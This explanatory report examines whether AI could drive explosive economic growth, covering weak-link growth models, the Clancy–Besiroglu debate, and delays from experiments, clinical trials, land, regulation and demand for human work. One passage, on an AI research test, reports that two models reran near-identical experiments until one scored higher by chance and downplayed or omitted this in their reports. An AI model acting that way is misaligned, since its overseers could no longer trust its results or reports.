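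Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with a model in which automation produces ideas and ideas speed up automation. If machines keep improving at their historical pace across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate. For the first 75 years, the results look the same whether machines can eventually do every task or people must always do 3% of them.

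In their other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is a sign that the model has broken down, but growth would pass 20% well before then. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary. In the version Jones presented in May 2026, growth in this simulation reaches 13% by 2040.

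Weak links delay explosive growth but don't rule it out, even in the model built to show their importance. The delay is a few decades or more than a century, depending on how fast machines improve. Which simulation is closer to the truth depends on whether AI resembles past automation, and critics of the paper think it doesn't.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that new ideas in the model improve machines equally at all tasks, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. Besiroglu made the same point in the debate, and Clancy replied that rising wages have always given companies this incentive, yet growth has not accelerated. Coey also notes that the model has no separate stock of digital workers and no way for AI to improve itself. But he has not built a model with these features, and admits that suggesting them is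 much easier than building one.

In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor instead disputes the assumed pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people seem likely to keep doing for decades, including running a kindergarten classroom, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks the economy needs, because general-purpose robots will have arrived, and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Once no essential task needs a person, the elasticity between human and machine tasks no longer matters. Bayesian Investor accepts that energy and other physical limits would still hold output back. The forecast depends almost entirely on the robots, and the blogger's evidence for them is mostly progress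 on mental tasks, which the blogger assumes will carry over to physical ones.

World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* takes a position between these views. It acknowledges that bottlenecks are important but shows that automating new tasks fast enough can offset them.

### Why cheap industries shrink

Near the end of the debate, Clancy argued that some industries might see explosive progress without much effect on GDP. GDP weights each industry by how much people spend on it. If a service becomes very cheap and people don't want vastly more of it, they spend less on it, and further progress in it adds little to GDP growth.

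Computers fit this description. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of American business income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even as computing power multiplied. Software is about 2% of GDP, and they estimate that with an elasticity of 0.3, an infinite amount of it would raise output by less than 1%. Unlimited machine labour for the half of human work that a person could do remotely at a computer would raise output by less than a fifth.

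That last figure is so low partly because, in that calculation, people stop working once AI takes over their tasks. If they all moved to the remaining tasks, as they do in Clancy's model and in Erdil and Besiroglu's, the gain would be about 78%. Neither assumption is realistic. Accountants can retrain as electricians or carers, but not all of them will, and those who do will need time.

In all these models, a low elasticity makes an automated industry's share of income fall. The growth figures already include this effect, so it is not an additional obstacle on top of bottlenecks. Besiroglu drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same process. He expected knowledge work to become a small part of the economy, as farming did after machines took over ploughing and harvesting. Construction and manufacturing would then make up more of GDP, giving investors more reason to automate them.

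### What the evidence showed by 2026

AI has advanced most clearly in software. Jones told his audience in May 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model since overtaken by newer ones, did better than any human on the company's two-hour coding exam. He also gave examples of how slowly such abilities can spread. Self-driving cars were still at an early stage more than 20 years after a 2005 race for driverless vehicles. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job.

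Productivity data are harder to interpret. Jones and Tonetti measure productivity growth, the part of output growth that extra workers and machines don't explain, at 1.2% a year in American business from 1950 to 2023. Their figures for individual industries such as software stop in 2017, and Bayesian Investor argues that AI had not yet spread far enough to affect such data. Jones and Tonetti also cite conflicting forecasts. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, while a reply by Aghion and Simon Bunel estimates 0.7 points. Either effect could be hard to detect in total productivity growth. AI could also contribute a great deal without raising the usual growth rate, if it replaces older sources of growth as they run out.

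The two sides may still disagree as AI becomes more capable. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because the experts disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Disagreement about how soon it will arrive explains much less of the difference.

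## How far can AI shorten experiments and remove other delays?

Even an AI that could do every task would sometimes have to wait. Many of Clancy's "billion little bottlenecks" are delays of this kind, and others are rules, shortages and preferences that more intelligence might not change. Clancy listed many examples in his debate with Besiroglu, and suspected he was missing many more because such details are hard to see from outside an industry.

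Some of his examples concern what AI would need before it could take over a job. Most work involves physical tasks, so AI would need capable robots to do it. Some industries may run short of raw materials such as rare earth metals. In other jobs, nobody has written down what the workers know, and an AI might have to learn it on the job as slowly as a human apprentice. That delay may matter less because, as Erdil and Besiroglu point out, developers can train an AI system once and run many copies. Even if the first robot plumber needed years of practice, its copies could start work at once.

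Other delays would remain after the machines were ready. Crops take a season to grow, and people have only so many hours a day for films and games. Researchers have to wait for diseases to progress and for social programmes to take effect. Many people want a human musician, teacher or judge. Builders need planning permission, drug companies need clinical trials, and doctors, accountants and plumbers need licences.

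Clancy's last group is contests in which rivals' gains in intelligence cancel each other out. If two rival advertisers both buy better AI, they may spend more and end up with the same customers. He expected similar arms races in politics and patent disputes. Besiroglu did not reply to this point, and it is not among the nine objections he and Erdil later reviewed. Such contests would waste some of AI's work, but they wouldn't stop other industries from growing unless they took up a large share of the digital workers.

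### How waiting limits progress

Besiroglu imagined a world that puts 1,000 times as much mental effort into research. An illustrative calculation shows why progress might not speed up by anything like that much. Suppose that a share w of the time it takes to develop a technology is waiting that nobody can shorten, and that AI makes everything else s times as fast. If each advance builds on the one before, the pace of progress rises by a factor of:

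1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

With w at one-tenth and s at 1,000, progress is 9.9 times as fast. Even if all the other work became instant, it would be only ten times as fast. If waiting takes a quarter of the time, the limit is four times as fast. The table shows how much of the waiting time AI would have to remove to make tenfold progress possible.

| Share of development time spent waiting | Limit on progress if waiting stays the same | Waiting time that would allow tenfold progress |
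|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times as fast | Same as now |
| 25% | 4 times | Two-fifths of what it is now |
| 50% | 2 times | One-fifth |
| 90% | 1.1 times | One-ninth |

The limit applies to a chain of advances in which each depends on the one before, and matters less for unrelated projects. If drug companies could test a thousand times as many unrelated drugs at once, each test would take as long as before, but once the first tests finished, a thousand times as many results would arrive each year.

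### Besiroglu's three ways to wait less

Besiroglu first suggested running many tests in parallel. Engineers could launch tens or hundreds of rocket designs at almost the same time, instead of launching one, watching it explode and trying a new design the next year. He acknowledged that this is wasteful and does not let engineers refine each design in turn. But he argued that people would gladly pay for the waste if experiments were holding back the whole economy.

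Parallel tests work well when researchers can list the options in advance. Suppose the best dose of a drug is one of 1,024 possible doses, and each trial shows only whether the best dose lies above or below a chosen point. Running one trial at a time, a researcher can halve the range with each trial and find the best dose in ten rounds. Running 31 trials at once takes two rounds and 62 trials. Finishing in one round takes 1,023 trials. Researchers can therefore remove most of the waiting with a moderate number of extra trials, but removing the second round takes far more.

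Parallel tests don't shorten any single test, and they are much less useful when one result determines what is worth testing next. If a rocket explodes because of a fault that nobody imagined, a hundred rockets launched on the same day may all share the fault. Engineers can start on a better design only after they see the explosion.

Besiroglu also expected AI to design more informative experiments and make some experiments unnecessary. For example, AI could draw on the results of all earlier drug trials, or simulate cars, rockets and computer chips in detail. Clancy thought these replies were speculative, and in 2023 there was little evidence either way.

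### Experiments on computers

Much of the evidence since then comes from AI research, where an experiment usually means training a model and measuring how well it performs. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently AI models choose such experiments, using eight research problems on subjects such as selecting training data. The model being tested decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a second AI system, the same in every attempt, wrote the code. Each attempt could use one AI chip for 40 hours, running one experiment at a time. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem.

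Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used chip time 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert's. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. These results support Besiroglu's claim that AI can learn more from each experiment. If AI could shorten all waiting by a factor of 2.3, the limit on progress in the table's second row would rise from four to about nine.

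The models' scores at the end of an attempt, regardless of how much chip time they had used, improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. The problems also suited machines, because a model could usually find out within ten minutes how good its solution was. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, but with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

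*TasteVal* does not test Besiroglu's idea of running experiments in parallel. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that more chips cannot replace more time, because a longer attempt allows more rounds of learning from results.

Researchers tested whether models could predict results without running the experiment, using 1,173 experiments from earlier attempts. The models had closed about half the gap between a crude forecast, which assumes each score will equal the last one, and a perfect forecast, which would still contain some errors because results vary at random. On the current trend, they would close 90% of the gap by October 2030. Skipping predictable experiments saves time, but researchers would still have to run the surprising ones, which probably teach them the most.

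Inventing a new method is harder than improving a solution. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques, and Fable 5 made no real improvement.

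Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and their reports downplayed or omitted this. Faster experiments save less time if people have to check every result. The human method was probably in the training data of two newer models, but they still failed to match it fully.

This was one test with one human method, but *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two other case studies. Jaffe and Sherburn also found no new components in the 540 AI solutions they classified, though the human experts did not invent any in their 40 hours either. These findings may soon be out of date. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities needed for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

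### Trials in bodies and factories

Experiments on people are much slower. In July 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced a Phase 3 trial, normally the last stage before approval, of rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The disease scars the lungs and often kills within two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico used AI to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. It says it usually finds a drug candidate in 12 to 18 months, compared with two and a half to four years by traditional methods. After that, its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters, "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

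The trial itself is conventional. Doctors give some patients the drug and others a placebo, and neither group knows which it has received. Half a century of faster computers has not changed this basic form. Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose in September 2026 (Insilico Medicine, 2026). According to *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026), the company plans to enrol the last patient in November 2028, see initial results in December 2029 and win approval in September 2030.

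Treatment accounts for only one of the four years from first dose to approval, since each of the 320 patients takes the drug or placebo for 52 weeks. Recruiting the patients takes about 26 months, more than half the total. GeneOnline reports that the trial uses 47 centres, so each needs to find only about one patient every four months. With ten times as many centres, and enough willing patients, recruitment might take less than three months. If everything except treatment became instant, first dose to approval would take one year instead of four.

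The year itself is harder to shorten, because the trial's main measure is how much lung capacity patients lose in a year. An earlier 12-week trial had promising results. Patients on the highest daily dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on the placebo lost 20. But the trial had just 71 patients, divided among four groups, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether a benefit lasts.

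Insilico identified the protein at the end of 2019, so the whole process will take nearly 11 years if the schedule holds. The 12-week and 52-week treatment periods make up about 11% of that time, and counting animal tests and the first safety trial in people would raise the share. Even perfect organisation and instant thinking could therefore make development at most about nine times as fast. AI has achieved much less so far. If it saved two years of early research, it shortened the process by about 15%. Besiroglu was probably right that money and better organisation could remove much of the waiting, but AI hasn't yet removed it.

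Tests of machines and factories are likely to fall between these cases. Engineers don't have to wait a year to see how a rocket engine responds, as doctors may with a patient. They also understand the engine's physics better than doctors understand the lungs, so simulation can replace more of the tests. But engineers still have to build the engine, and a simulation can't reveal a fault if they left its cause out of the model.

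### Materials, land and energy

Besiroglu was unconvinced by arguments that a particular resource would run short. He wanted evidence that the economy cannot do without the resource, that even advanced technology could hardly replace it, and that a great effort could not increase its supply roughly tenfold. He said he didn't know whether rare earth metals met these conditions.

Erdil and Besiroglu later applied similar reasoning to land and energy. Land would run out first, but on their figures for unused land, the economy could grow roughly 100-fold before it did, even if it needed land in fixed proportion to its output. That would allow about 17 years of growth at 30% a year, or 25 years at 20%. Explosive growth, as the debate defined it, needs only a sixfold rise in output.

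These estimates suggest that the Earth probably has enough resources for a decade of explosive growth, but they are much less informative about how quickly people could use them. Much of the spare land is now covered by farms or forests, and collecting more sunlight requires solar panels, power lines and permission to build them. The speed of construction may therefore matter more than the total supply of resources.

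### Regulation

Besiroglu thought regulation might hold growth near its historical rate, but he wasn't confident it would. He estimated that the cost of training a given AI model falls by 60% a year. A training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $10,000 in ten years, which a keen hobbyist could afford. To stop people from building such models, governments might need surveillance on an unprecedented scale. The potential gains would also give companies and countries strong reasons to remove or evade restrictions. Erdil and Besiroglu expected attempts at control to resemble nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it.

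This argument is mainly about bans on building AI, but most of Clancy's examples are rules about using it. A hobbyist might train an excellent AI doctor at home, but hospitals couldn't use it without legal permission. Clancy expected governments to update such rules eventually, through slow and messy democratic politics. Besiroglu himself noted that regulation has arguably held back nuclear power and human genetic modification.

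Erdil and Besiroglu cite Britain, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers to keep its industrial technology to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, smugglers carried machines and blueprints abroad and workers left anyway, and Britain eventually repealed the bans. This is good evidence that a country can't easily keep a valuable technology from its rivals, but weaker evidence about rules on using it at home, because Britain never tried to stop its own factories from using the machines.

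Besiroglu also raised the possibility that AI would make human labour almost worthless. Workers would then lose political power, and the owners of AI could use the technology to suppress protests and shape the rules in their favour. Clancy replied that this assumes AI has already become very powerful, and that its owners would not have that influence if other obstacles kept it weaker.

### Preference for human work

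Some customers will want a person even when a machine does the job better. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of chess, where computers beat every human player but people still pay to watch human tournaments. They guessed that people would insist on human work for 5% to 10% of today's tasks. Under their formula for partial automation, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7, output could rise several thousandfold before those tasks stopped further growth.

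They offer no measurements for the 5% to 10% figure, and the share could grow as people get richer and buy more personal service. But a preference for human work would have to cover a large part of the economy to prevent explosive growth by itself. They also suggest that AI systems might one day own property and buy things for themselves, in which case human tastes would no longer determine all demand.

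### Do the obstacles add up?

Clancy expected these obstacles to add up, though he did not think any one of them would prevent explosive growth. Materials would be scarce in one industry, data would be scarce in another, and regulation or waiting time would slow a third. Besiroglu's replies required many uncertain things to go well, and Clancy doubted that most of the possible paths led to explosive growth.

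Erdil and Besiroglu answer that the obstacles are correlated. If AI is good enough at solving problems to get around one, it is more likely to get around the others. Suppose, for illustration, that there are five obstacles and each has a 20% chance of blocking explosive growth. If they are independent, the chance that none blocks it is 0.8^5, or 33%. Now suppose that AI is equally likely to be very powerful or less powerful, and that each obstacle has a 5% chance of blocking growth in the first case and a 35% chance in the second. Each obstacle still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that none blocks growth rises to about 44%.

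Because the obstacles are correlated, several may also hold at once if AI turns out weaker than expected, as Clancy's reply about political power suggests. Erdil and Besiroglu accept this and add that a weaker AI would attract less investment and be easier to regulate because less money would be at stake.

Their argument is most persuasive for obstacles that better ideas can remove, such as a shortage of some metal. It is less persuasive for a year-long drug trial, a slow parliament or an audience that wants human musicians. It also addresses the chance that some obstacle blocks explosive growth completely, whereas Clancy expected many smaller delays, each slowing a different part of the economy. A powerful AI might shorten all of them and still leave enough delay to keep growth below 20% a year.
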